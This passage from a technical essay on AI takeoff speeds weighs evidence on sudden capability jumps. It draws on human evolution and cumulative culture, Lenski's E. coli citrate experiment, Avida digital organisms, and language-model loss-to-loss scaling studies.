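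Developers may also know what abilities they want but have no way to specify them, and so train on whatever tasks are easiest to measure and hope the skills carry over. Ngo gives the language model GPT-3 as an example. In that case usefulness is a second loss for the developers, much as culture was for natural selection, and wanting useful systems does little to make that loss fall smoothly.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ngo that the dispute is mainly about what the optimiser selects for, and much less about its skill. He would expect continuous progress even from developers as limited as natural selection, as long as they kept judging their systems by usefulness. He gave the example of a physicist who takes up abstract algebra late, for work on general relativity, and learns it much faster than a beginner would. The physicist's ability at algebra jumps while their ability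 at physics grows steadily. Shah argues that nobody would call the late start an oversight, since the aim was to learn physics, and that someone who had studied algebra from the beginning would have improved at it more gradually.

The example makes Christiano's explanation easy to understand, but it assumes the direct route is smooth. The physicist also learns quickly because of years of related practice. If culture depends on memory and social skill in the same way, a breeder selecting for culture would have to build those up first, and culture might stay rudimentary in the meantime.

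### Cliffs in the landscape

In *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, tristanm emphasises that evolution moves in small steps, because reproduction limits how much a genome can change from one generation to the next. If a series of small changes produced a huge change in intelligence, the landscape of intelligence must have steep places. These would exist even if selection had been aiming at something else at the time, and developers who aim at intelligence directly might be even more likely to reach them.

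A commenter defended Christiano by questioning when selection began to favour general intelligence. If it began only with the hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees), the long flat stretch beforehand has no bearing on how steep the landscape is. The rest of the rise could be continuous and fast only by evolutionary standards, and it need not be very steep. At 25 years per generation, 600,000 years is 24,000 generations, and an ability that grows by 0.01% per generation becomes eleven times as great in that time.

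Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of the view that AI could advance very suddenly, raised a different objection in his 2021 reply to Christiano. Selection for chipping handaxes, carrying water and outwitting other humans produced brains that could also build nuclear power stations, although nothing in human evolution selected for that. Humans and chimpanzees also differ by only a small number of genes. Yudkowsky concludes that some small changes to a mind add abilities in a vast range of subjects at once, and that such changes exist regardless of what selection rewards. He accepts that progress would look at least somewhat different if developers were aiming at general ability, but he complains that Christiano never works out what that progress would look like. In Yudkowsky's view, Christiano gives a reason why the human case might not apply and then simply presumes that progress is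 smooth.

That criticism is fair, because changing the objective removes some kinds of jump but not others. However, the human case does not show that a small genetic change produced all those abilities at once. People passed on discoveries for more than a million years between the first handaxes and the first nuclear reactor, and no one could have repeated that work alone.

### Knowledge that outlives the learner

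Quintin Pope bases his explanation on this accumulation in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (a "sharp left turn" is a sudden surge in an AI's capabilities). Animals learn throughout their lives and lose what they have learned when they die. On his account, genes were the only way to carry information forward until culture let humans pass some of their learning to the next generation. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. He estimates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in their culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. In his view, individual brains had been improving smoothly, and the sudden change was in how much of their learning outlived them.

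The estimate is crude, since nobody knows how much information a brain update carries or what fraction survives. The mechanism matters more, because it adds something that the earlier mathematics left out. If ability $A$ depends on both genes $\theta$ and accumulated culture $c$, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \nabla_\theta A \cdot \frac{d\theta}{dt} + \frac{\partial A}{\partial c}\,\frac{dc}{dt}$$

The relation between two losses on a single landscape includes only the first term, in which genes change. Once culture accumulates, the second term can dominate while genes hardly change, so ability can rise sharply without evolution crossing a cliff in the landscape. This weakens tristanm's inference considerably.

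Pope sees no equivalent in AI training. Developers put most of their computing power into one large run and keep what the model learns, rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result and keeping only a slight adjustment to the starting design. He therefore thinks forecasters should stop using human evolution as evidence about the pace of AI. He still considers a fast takeoff possible for other reasons, such as AI systems speeding up AI research or seeking out their own training data.

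Jan Kulveit's *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* disputes the biology. Animals already pass on information through teaching, imitation, symbiotic microbes, hormones in the womb and structures such as beaver dams. About 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same, which Kulveit takes as evidence of a large capacity for learning by imitation. He asks why animals did not pass on more knowledge if doing so was so valuable and they already had the means.

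Kulveit suggests that culture may have been the discovery. Ideas spread from brain to brain, and they die out unless each holder passes them to more than one other person on average. If each holder reaches 0.9 new people, the number of holders after 20 rounds is 12% of what it was. If each reaches 1.1, it is almost seven times what it was. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about nuclear reactors, where a slight change in how many new neutrons each neutron produces decides whether the reaction dies out or grows. Kulveit also imagines that the first self-spreading piece of culture was a specific string of 128 bits, useless unless copied exactly. He argues that nobody knows whether human history resembled this or Pope's steady improvement with a blocked outlet, so nobody can rule out that it holds a lesson about sudden change in AI.

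### The pace of change in the record

Brain size seems to have grown gradually, at least within species. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analyses 285 measurements of hominin skull capacity. Because dates, body sizes and family trees are uncertain, each model was run on 1,000 versions of the data. Brains grew relative to body size over the lifetime of each species, and the appearance of new species did not explain the growth. Brains also tended to grow faster in later species, with a correlation of 0.74 between how recent a species was and how steep its trend was. The paper concludes that growth was gradual but accelerating, contrary to the older view of short bursts separated by long periods without change.

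The evidence for acceleration is fairly good. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* compared statistical models of the same trait and found that the two that included acceleration fitted better than the two that did not. Whether the growth was smooth is more controversial. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* finds frequent periods of stasis and rejects a smooth, gradual expansion. But even with pauses the change was slow. The same paper reports that average brain volume rose from about 350 millilitres to 1,499 over some seven million years. That is about 0.0005% per generation, or 0.005% if all the growth took place in a tenth of the time.

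Brain size is only a rough guide to ability, and tools are a more direct one. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps needed to make different kinds of stone tool. Their sample covered 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology*. For comparison, Paige and Perreault looked at tools made by other primates, by inexperienced people and by random flaking, none of which requires accumulated culture. These took between 1 and 6 steps, according to Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024).

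| Period | Steps in making a stone tool |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

The maximum rose by 3 steps in the 1.2 million years of the middle period and by 11 in the 600,000 years after it. By the measure used for sudden advances in technology, the later rise is 3.8 million years ahead of a straight-line trend, or about 1.4 million years ahead of an exponential one, and either would count as a jump. But these ranges do not show when in those 600,000 years the most complex tools appeared. A sample's maximum also tends to rise with its size, so the comparison is less reliable if more of the sequences come from recent times.

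Another measure puts the turning point later. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, listed 103 Stone Age practices, from stone hammers to burials, and judged the simplest way each could have been passed on. Learners could pick up the oldest practices by watching. From about 2 million to 400,000 years ago, experts mostly had to demonstrate deliberately, and from about 300,000 years ago they had to explain as they worked. Practices that people had to learn in separate modules became the norm only after about 75,000 years ago. The researchers place a tipping point for modern language between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago, well after tool complexity began to rise.

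Older and more delicate objects may have rotted away, so Colagè and d'Errico scored each practice for how well its traces survive and how easily archaeologists detect them. These scores did not predict when the practice first appeared, and shifting the dates by up to 20% barely changed the order. The overall pattern is a series of changes at different times. The teaching scores are still judgements by the two researchers and the specialists they consulted. A commenter on *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* places the real break later still, at the start of farming about 12,000 years ago, and says farming began independently in six places. A single new mutation could not easily explain six independent origins, so they fit Pope's emphasis on culture better than a leap in the design of the brain.

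### Whether selection really ignored technology

Christiano's premise is plausible for chimpanzees but harder to defend for hominins. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews evidence that tools affected survival from at least 3.3 million years ago, because hominins used them to obtain and prepare food. People today with longer fingers and a stronger precision grip use stone flakes more efficiently, so similar differences could have affected which hominins survived. A hand bone from 1.42 million years ago already has a projection that steadies the hand under the loads of toolmaking. Key warns that several of these proposed links are conjecture, and that it is unclear whether big tools shaped the hand or the hand made big tools possible. But he thinks genes and culture drove each other's evolution for far longer than two million years.

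If Key is right, tools mattered to fitness for about 2.7 million years before their complexity increased rapidly. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the early Oldowan record long enough to suggest that hominins had lost the knowledge of toolmaking. This pattern looks more like a plateau in complexity while selection already favoured tools than a late change in what selection favoured.

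Christiano can answer that selection for using tools is not selection for accumulating culture. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* argues that early toolmakers may have worked out their techniques without copying them. If so, selection could have favoured better hands for millions of years and accurate copying only much later. Nobody has directly measured when selection for accurate copying began.

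### Which mechanism fits

A change in what selection rewarded probably explains part of the human case, mainly the long period before hominins depended on tools. Christiano's argument is strongest for this period, when selecting for culture from the start would have helped. Such a change does not easily explain why tools stayed simple for so long after they became important.

Counting a copied tool as a success only if every step is right explains that better. If a learner copies each step correctly 90% of the time and errors are independent, a 7-step tool comes out right 48% of the time and an 18-step tool 15% of the time. At 97% accuracy per step, the success rates rise to 81% and 58%. The better copier gains much more on the complex tool, and a group that can keep complex tools has more to build on. The saddle-point mechanism could apply to language, since speaking and listening are useful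 only together. A switch between two solutions could describe a population crossing a fitness valley from individual to social learning, but then fitness should have jumped too, and we have no record of average fitness to test this.

The most likely account combines a shift in rewards with copying that became good enough for culture to accumulate, after which culture changed much faster than genes. If so, human evolution is weak evidence that minds can cross thresholds, and weaker evidence that AI developers would meet cliffs while training a single system. It also cannot settle statement 3, because it happened only once, under selection for fitness. Ngo and Shah discussed an experiment that would settle it, breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a rise about as abrupt as the human one. Shah expected a smoother rise, at least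 if the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. This would take far too long with monkeys, but biologists can rerun evolution with bacteria and digital organisms.

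## Evolution in the laboratory: bacteria and digital organisms

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski put one strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* into twelve flasks and let the twelve populations evolve separately. Each day researchers move 1% of every population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose, and the bacteria double six or seven times before the glucose runs out. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations. They can later revive the frozen bacteria to make a strain compete with its ancestor or to restart evolution from an earlier point.

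Fitness in this experiment is a strain's growth rate relative to the ancestor's when the two share a flask. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, fitness rose by about 70% over 50,000 generations in a typical population, and typical populations differed from each other by only a few percent. In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues fitted curves to these measurements. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories in the long-term evolution* reports that a power law, in which gains slow down but never stop, fitted much better than a curve with an upper limit. How smooth the rise looks depends on the scale, because early on fitness rose in steps as one beneficial mutation after another took over a population.

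The second trait is the ability to eat citrate. The liquid contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose, a holdover from an old recipe. *E. coli* can use citrate once it is inside the cell, but when oxygen is present the bacterium does not make the protein that brings citrate in. None of the twelve populations used this food for about 31,000 generations, and then one began to. The science writer Carl Zimmer reports that citrate eaters made up 0.5% of that population at generation 31,500 and 19% about a thousand generations later, then nearly vanished by generation 33,000. Soon afterwards they became the majority, and the population grew several-fold.

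Population size and fitness are different measures. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations beat the ancestor in competition but yield fewer cells than it does when each grows alone. Before citrate use evolved, selection had been raising fitness for about 15 years without raising the number of cells.

### How one population came to eat citrate

*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) divides the change into three stages. Mutations first created a genetic background in which the trait could evolve (potentiation). The trait then appeared in a weak form (actualisation), and further mutations made it useful (refinement).

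Actualisation came from a mutation that duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters containing the gene *citT* and left the two copies side by side. *citT* encodes a transporter that brings citrate into the cell in exchange for succinate, a similar molecule. The duplication put one copy of *citT* under the control of a promoter (a stretch of DNA that starts the reading of nearby genes) belonging to another gene, *rnk*. Unlike the usual *citT* promoter, the *rnk* promoter works in the presence of oxygen.

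The new trait gave little benefit at first. When Blount and colleagues engineered a single copy of the new arrangement into a potentiated strain, the strain took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to start growing on citrate, whereas cells in the experiment move to fresh liquid every 24 hours. The strain still had a fitness advantage of 1.0%. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive*, measured an advantage of 2.2% in the earliest citrate eater found in the frozen samples.

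Refinement greatly improved growth on citrate. The early citrate eaters acquired extra copies of the new arrangement, up to nine in one strain, and Blount and colleagues found that adding many copies to a potentiated strain was enough to make it grow well on citrate. Leon and colleagues instead credit a mutation affecting *dctA*, a gene for a transporter that recovers the lost succinate. Blount and colleagues had doubted this explanation because a strain from generation 33,000 without the mutation grew better on citrate than one with it.

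The trait therefore appeared with hardly any effect on fitness, and the jump in population size came at least 1,500 generations later. Fitness probably rose quickly in this population too once citrate use was efficient, since the improved strains overtook their rivals. An average over twelve populations would partly hide that rise, because a 12% gain in one population would raise the average by only about 1% if the others stayed level. Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli in a novel citrate-only resource*, let citrate eaters evolve for another 2,500 generations and found rapid improvement, but also a lot of cell death and some apparent declines in fitness.

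### Replaying evolution from the freezer

Citrate eating might have needed one extraordinarily rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or it might have depended on the population's history. To find out, researchers restarted evolution from 270 frozen strains. They obtained 17 new citrate eaters, all from strains dating from generation 20,000 or later. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia* (Blount, 2011) reports no citrate eaters among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor or 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations.

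By then the population had split into three long-lived branches. In the branch that had produced the original citrate eaters, 8 of the 37 strains tested produced them again, compared with 4 of 152 in the other two. Blount and colleagues infer at least two potentiating mutations, one before the branches separated and another within the successful branch. Strains in the replays also gained the trait through different mutations, including duplications with different boundaries and insertions of mobile DNA near *citT*. So the genetic background mattered more than any one way of switching the gene on.

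Leon and colleagues later complicated this account. They inserted an active copy of *citT* into the ancestor and 23 earlier strains and measured its effect on fitness. It was slightly beneficial in the ancestor but harmful in 11 of the 23 strains, cutting fitness by more than 20% in five of them. Along the lineage that eventually produced the citrate eaters, the effect changed sign twice.

| Strains in that lineage | Effect of active *citT* on fitness |
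|---|---|
| Ancestor and early strains | +1.7% |
| 10,000 to 20,000 generations | −5.4% |
| 25,000 to 27,000 generations | +0.4% |
| 29,000 generations onwards | +2.4% |

The early benefit is uncertain, since its confidence interval reaches zero. If it was real, something else must have prevented the trait from becoming established at the start, and Leon and colleagues think it was competition. A strain with a 2% advantage that starts as one cell among 500 million needs about 1,400 generations to make up half the population, while a rival with a 10% advantage needs fewer than 300. While large improvements in glucose use were still available, a weak citrate eater would usually have died out before it could acquire the refining mutations. By generation 29,000 the large improvements had become rare, and an advantage of 2.4% was among the best available.

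The change from harmful to beneficial seems to have been a by-product of selection for growth on acetate, which the bacteria excrete as they grow on glucose. Some of them evolved to eat it. According to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation in a long-term*, this altered their metabolism so that access to citrate became slightly beneficial. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation in the Lenski* identifies one of the mutations involved, which improved growth on acetate and later helped save the weak citrate eaters from extinction.

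This partly matches the mechanism Christiano proposed for human evolution, in which selection came to favour a trait that had been neutral or selected against. Here, though, the environment stayed the same, and the slope changed because the bacteria had moved to a different part of the fitness landscape.

### Selecting for citrate use directly

Statement 3 of the argument holds that a second trait would not have jumped if selection had targeted it from the start. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) came close to testing this in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*. They grew *E. coli* with citrate as the only food, or with a small amount of glucose or glycerol added and a week between transfers. They obtained 46 independent strains that could eat citrate. The first mutations took as few as 12 generations, and the refinements came within 100.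 Lenski's ancestral strain also evolved the ability in liquid with the same amounts of glucose and citrate as he had used. It took nine weeks, or about 60 generations at one transfer a week.

Leon and colleagues attribute the difference to starvation. Between weekly transfers, a cell that can use citrate keeps growing for days while its rivals cannot grow at all, so even a weak version of the trait is extremely valuable. A slower start on glucose no longer matters much, and improvements in glucose use no longer hinder the evolution of citrate use.

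Direct selection thus produced the trait hundreds of times sooner, which supports Christiano's view that a neglected trait can have easy improvements available. But the trait did not necessarily arrive more smoothly. After the researchers deleted *citT* from one strain, it never produced a citrate eater, and the other strains still needed a discrete mutation to switch the gene on. Until that mutation occurs, a population cannot grow on citrate at all, so there is no growth for selection to improve gradually.

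Van Hofwegen and colleagues conclude that the long wait in Lenski's flasks was an artefact of the conditions, and that the bacteria did not need 33,000 generations of preparation. That conclusion fits their own conditions better than Lenski's, where the genetic background clearly affected whether the first mutation helped. Nine years later, Minnich and Hovde (2025) still disputed the interpretation in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, noting that no further citrate eaters had arisen in Lenski's experiment in another 20 years.

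### Programs that evolve logic

The bacteria already had a working transporter gene and most of the metabolism they needed. Direct selection is much less effective when the target is further away, as Lenski, Ofria and colleagues showed in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. They used Avida, a software system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Each population held 3,600 programs. The ancestor had 50 instructions and could only copy itself.

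A program ran faster, and so reproduced faster, if it performed any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The two simplest each doubled its speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. If even one bit of the output was wrong, the program's speed did not increase. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The only built-in logic operation was nand, and a program had to use it at least five times to perform EQU.

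The researchers varied which functions earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

Populations rewarded only for EQU tried more programs than those rewarded for all nine functions, with an average of 21.5 million different programs against 12.2 million. But an EQU program required at least 16 mutations to the ancestor, and selection did not favour the first 15. Fifty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%, but the difference from 23 out of 50 is far too large to be chance.

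This is strong evidence against statement 3 as a general rule. Selecting for the target alone produced no progress, but rewarding simpler functions as well produced progress in almost half of the runs. Selecting for the target alone creates a flat landscape, as does training a language model only on whether its whole answer is correct. In both cases, rewarding easier problems gives the optimiser a signal to follow.

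EQU still appeared suddenly when simpler functions were rewarded. In 19 of the 23 successful populations, the first program to perform EQU differed from its parent by one mutation, and in the other four by two. In a case that Lenski and colleagues traced in detail, the first EQU program had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Of those 35, 22 were also needed for simpler functions. The mutation just before the one that produced EQU had cut fitness by more than half, but EQU did not work without it.

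Fitness jumped when EQU appeared, because EQU was one of the functions that selection rewarded. In the case they traced, the last mutation added EQU, which multiplied the program's speed by 32, and removed a function that had multiplied it by 4, so the program became eight times as fast. Fitness rises more evenly over a whole run. Performing all nine functions doubles a program's speed 25 times, and EQU accounts for five of those doublings.

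An alternative to choosing stepping stones is to give partial credit for EQU, say for each correct bit, but such a score can reward some useful steps and penalise others. Lenski and colleagues did not try this, though the scores are easy to work out. On random inputs, a program that outputs the AND of the two strings gets 75% of the bits right. One that outputs their NAND, which is among the easiest functions to evolve, gets 25%, worse than guessing. XOR is the opposite of EQU, so it gets every bit wrong, even though flipping every bit of its output would solve the problem.

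### Who chose the stepping stones

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by picking simpler functions from which they knew EQU could be built, and by setting larger rewards for harder ones. They reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate forms, and that EQU never evolved without them. They also show that the exact choice of functions was not critical. Under each of the 36 reward schemes that left out one or two simpler functions, some populations evolved EQU, and the overall success rate of 34% was not significantly lower than the 46% when all the simpler functions were rewarded.

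This is a good defence of the experiment as a model of evolution, but it is less reassuring for someone trying to build a system with a particular ability, who may not know which simpler abilities lead to it. The *E. coli* experiment shows that these simpler abilities can arise without anyone choosing them. Nobody rewarded growth on acetate as preparation for citrate, though this happened in only one of the twelve populations.

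Later work with Avida reduced the experimenters' role somewhat. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, programs evolved alongside parasites that stole their processing time. A parasite could infect a host only if both performed the same logic function, so hosts could escape by switching to functions that the parasites had not yet evolved. Hosts evolved more complex functions with parasites than without them. The parasites created the pressure to evolve harder functions, but the researchers still wrote the list of functions that hosts could use.

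## Prediction losses on different texts: a case without jumps

In the bacteria and in Avida, the second trait was a single ability that arrived through one or two mutations. Language models let researchers compare two much broader quantities, by training a model to predict one body of text and measuring how well it predicts another. Both losses are averages of the per-token loss $-\ln p$ over many tokens. If the second loss jumped while the first fell slowly, a plot of one against the other would contain a cliff.

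### The shifted power law

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 language models, 88 on each of six datasets that ranged from ordinary web pages to pure computer code. The models had between 20 million and 1.7 billion parameters. For one model measured on two texts, this curve fitted well:

$$L_1 \approx K\,(L_0 - E_0)^{\kappa} + E_{1|0}$$

$L_0$ is the loss on the training text and $L_1$ the loss on the other text. $E_0$ is the loss that would remain on the training text with unlimited parameters and data, and $E_{1|0}$ is the loss that this ideal model of the training text would have on the other text. The researchers first estimated $E_0$ and $E_{1|0}$ from the way each loss falls as models and datasets grow, which left only $K$ and $\kappa$ to fit. $K$ sets the scale of the curve, and $\kappa$ determines how it bends. If $\kappa$ is 1,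 the curve is a straight line. As the training loss falls, each further reduction lowers the other loss by less if $\kappa$ is above 1 and by more if it is below 1.

The next table applies their fitted values to models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. HellaSwag is a test of finding the sensible ending to a short passage, and ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions. For both, the loss is measured on the text of the correct answer. The last row corresponds roughly to the largest model they trained on FineWeb-Edu, according to their scaling law.

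| Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on HellaSwag ($\kappa = 1.08$) | Loss on ARC-Easy ($\kappa = 0.36$) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.08 | 4.80 |
| 2.5 | 2.59 | 3.79 |
| 2.2 | 2.31 | 2.83 |

The HellaSwag loss falls almost one for one with the training loss. The ARC-Easy loss falls twice as fast as the training loss between the first two rows and more than three times as fast between the last two. By the chain-rule relation, a jump against the training loss requires the ratio of these rates to rise. In the formula, the ratio is $K\kappa(L_0 - E_0)^{\kappa-1}$, which grows without limit as $L_0$ approaches its floor $E_0$ if $\kappa$ is below 1.

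There is still no jump against compute, because the training loss approaches its floor ever more slowly. Suppose $L_0 - E_0 = aC^{-b}$, where $C$ is compute. Substituting this into the curve gives

$$L_1 - E_{1|0} = K a^{\kappa}\, C^{-\kappa b}$$

so the second loss is also a power law in compute, whatever the value of $\kappa$. The fits for FineWeb-Edu imply that $b$ is about 0.22 when developers choose the best model size for their budget. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes 39% of the reducible loss on the training text and 16% of the reducible loss on ARC-Easy. Since the percentages stay the same while the remainder shrinks, every tenfold increase achieves less than the one before.

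Brandfonbrener and colleagues also compared pairs of models with the same number of parameters and training tokens but different training data, measuring each on its own kind of text. The same type of curve links these losses, with $\kappa$ between 0.88 and 1.13. Both extremes come from StarCoder (code) and SlimPajama (mostly web text), depending on which loss predicts the other. The second model in each pair optimises the second loss directly, so this comparison tests statement 3. That model's loss is smooth, as Christiano would expect. But the loss on the second text is also smooth when a model trains on something else, so the choice of target doesn't affect smoothness here. It does affect the level, since training on one text can leave a much higher floor on another than direct training would.

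Fitting a smooth curve to existing results does not prove much, so the researchers also trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on each dataset, using about 20 times the compute of the largest model in the fits. They predicted its losses from their earlier FineWeb-Edu results and eight small models trained on the same data. The average error was 1.6% for HellaSwag and 10.2% for ARC-Easy. A large jump between the small and large models would have made the HellaSwag error much larger. The ARC-Easy error is large enough that some irregularity is possible there.

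### What sets the curve, and where it fits badly

These results come from the end of each training run, so they might not show a brief jump partway through. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) also covered the middle of training, using more than 6,000 saved versions of models. They changed one feature of the training set-up at a time and checked whether the curve moved. The features included the architecture, the tokenizer (which divides text into tokens), the model's size, the length of text it reads at once, the learning rate and the training data.

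Only changing the data moved the curve much. The area between the old and new curves was 0.22 for that change and at most 0.02 for any other change from the baseline. For example, Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which processes text in a very different way, had similar losses at about 420 million parameters when trained on the same data. After training on FineWeb-Edu, both had a loss of 2.90 on it, and their losses on the Pile, a more varied collection, were 3.89 and 4.02. After training on the Pile instead, both had a loss of 3.32 on FineWeb-Edu and 2.75 on the Pile.

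Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, got a similar result when they moved the normalisation layers in a transformer, which makes training much more delicate. When they plotted benchmark accuracy against pretraining loss, models with either design fell on the same curve. They stress that this relationship does not hold when the training data change. Even when models share a curve, that curve could contain a sudden jump.

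The choice of optimiser, which tristanm expected to matter, seems to make little difference to the curve for broad collections of text. Chen and colleagues found that AdamW, the standard choice, and Muon, a newer method that reached a lower pretraining loss, produced nearly identical curves when plotted this way. Some models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues downloaded did not fall on the expected curve, possibly because they used the same weights to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens. Runs with plain Adam generally failed to converge, so the researchers left them out.

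The fits are worst at high losses, so a jump would be easiest to miss there. Brandfonbrener and colleagues could not tell whether the scatter in this region was noise or a real departure from the power law. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also saw some misfit in this region, which mostly contains models early in training.

Some pairs of datasets also behave differently. For models trained on text with little or no code, the curve for code bends strongly, and further improvement on English eventually brings little improvement on code, so a straight line would extrapolate badly. Even the power law depends on good estimates of the two floors, which are hard to obtain. The researchers attribute many of the failures to poor estimates, and they acknowledge that other pairs of datasets might break the pattern.

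### Equal pretraining loss, different results

Two models can have the same pretraining loss and still differ on other tasks. Chen and colleagues designed their training method, Nexus, to produce such differences. Pretraining data come from many sources, and each source has its own optimum, the parameter setting that minimises its loss. A model can reach a given average loss if its parameters lie between distant optima with very low losses on their own sources, or if they lie close to optima with slightly higher losses. In a simplified model where every loss is a bowl with curvature $a$, the expected loss on a new task exceeds the training loss by $a\sigma^2/K$, where $\sigma^2$ measures how widely the optima are spread and $K$ here is the number of sources. Bringing the optima closer together therefore lowers the expected loss on new tasks even if the training loss stays the same.

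Nexus does this indirectly. It makes a temporary copy of the model and takes a small step on each of several batches of data in turn. The copy's total movement then replaces the usual gradient. Because each step starts where the previous one ended, the result includes a push towards places where the gradients of different batches agree.

The main comparison used two models with 3 billion parameters, the same data and the same settings:

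| Measure | AdamW | AdamW with Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 1.606 | 1.602 |
| Loss on unfamiliar text | 1.302 | 1.290 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 44% | 59% |
| MATH500 (harder maths) | 32% | 40% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 43% | 47% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.8% | 29.6% |
| Average of eight benchmarks | 37.1% | 40.3% |

The 15-point gain on GSM8K disappeared when the researchers repeated the comparison with a different learning-rate schedule, where AdamW scored 60% and Nexus 59%. The average over the eight benchmarks still rose, from 41.0% to 43.4%, and the loss on GSM8K answers still fell. The proposed mechanism does not fully explain the original GSM8K gain, since the alignment between the pretraining gradient and the GSM8K gradient fell slightly in the main comparison, from 0.037 to 0.033. The evidence is better for a small, general improvement at equal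 pretraining loss than for a large one in mathematics.

The finding that optimisers hardly matter holds for methods in ordinary use, but Nexus also shows that a method designed to favour agreement between data sources can move a model off the usual curve. Even then, the loss on unfamiliar text changed by only 0.012. This is a difference between two finished models, and it could arise without a jump in either model's loss.

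### When further pretraining does harm

The second measure can even get worse while the optimised loss improves. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) describes models trained on EEG recordings, which capture the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. During pretraining, a model fills in hidden parts of the recordings. The researchers then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, separately on each of 23 tasks, such as identifying sleep stages.

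Between the 29th and 49th passes through the data, one model's pretraining loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079, while its average accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 59.05% to 57.07%. The researchers picked the 29th pass because it had the highest score of those they tested, so chance probably exaggerates the decline. But a model trained on a larger dataset also lost about two points, with declines on 16 of the 23 tasks. The decline is gradual, so a plot of accuracy against pretraining loss would show accuracy falling as the loss improved, but no sudden drop.

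A similar problem in language models is called catastrophic overtraining. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, did worse after instruction tuning (fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests) if it had first trained on more than 2.5 trillion tokens. The damage extended to standard reasoning and question answering. OLMo-7B, seven times as large, showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens.

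Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the problem to the size of the training steps. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ cannot settle where the curvature of the loss surface exceeds $2/\eta$. In the valley $(w-3)^2$, whose curvature is 2, any step size above 1 moves the system further from the minimum with each step. Developers usually reduce the step size late in pretraining, which allows the model to enter sharper regions. Fine-tuning from a sharper region disturbs more of what the model had learned. Fine-tuning with smaller steps does less damage, even when it reaches the same loss on the new data.

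One of their results comes closer to a jump. The developers of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, kept the step size constant for most of pretraining and then reduced it. The harm done by fine-tuning rose suddenly when the reduction began. Rofin and colleagues studied mostly small models and acknowledge that their evidence for the cause is partly correlational, but the timing supports their explanation. A forecaster who extrapolated from earlier pretraining would have missed the change. The developers knew when they would reduce the step size, so they could have tested for a change at that point.

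The EEG and overtraining results concern a different kind of second loss from the one in the power law. Performance after fine-tuning depends on a second training run as well as on the pretrained model. Fine-tuning cannot fully explain the EEG results, though, because the performance of another of the models declined even when the researchers kept its parameters fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its outputs.

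### What averaging hides

Losses on broad collections of text are smooth partly because each is an average over very many predictions. Suppose a skill affects one token in 10,000, and the probability a model gives those tokens suddenly rises from 1% to 90%. The loss on them falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average loss falls by only 0.00045. Chen and colleagues treat as negligible a difference almost nine times that size. If the same skill affected a fifth of the tokens, the average would fall by 0.9, which would be obvious. So the absence of jumps depends on the text being varied, and on the many skills it requires not all improving at once.

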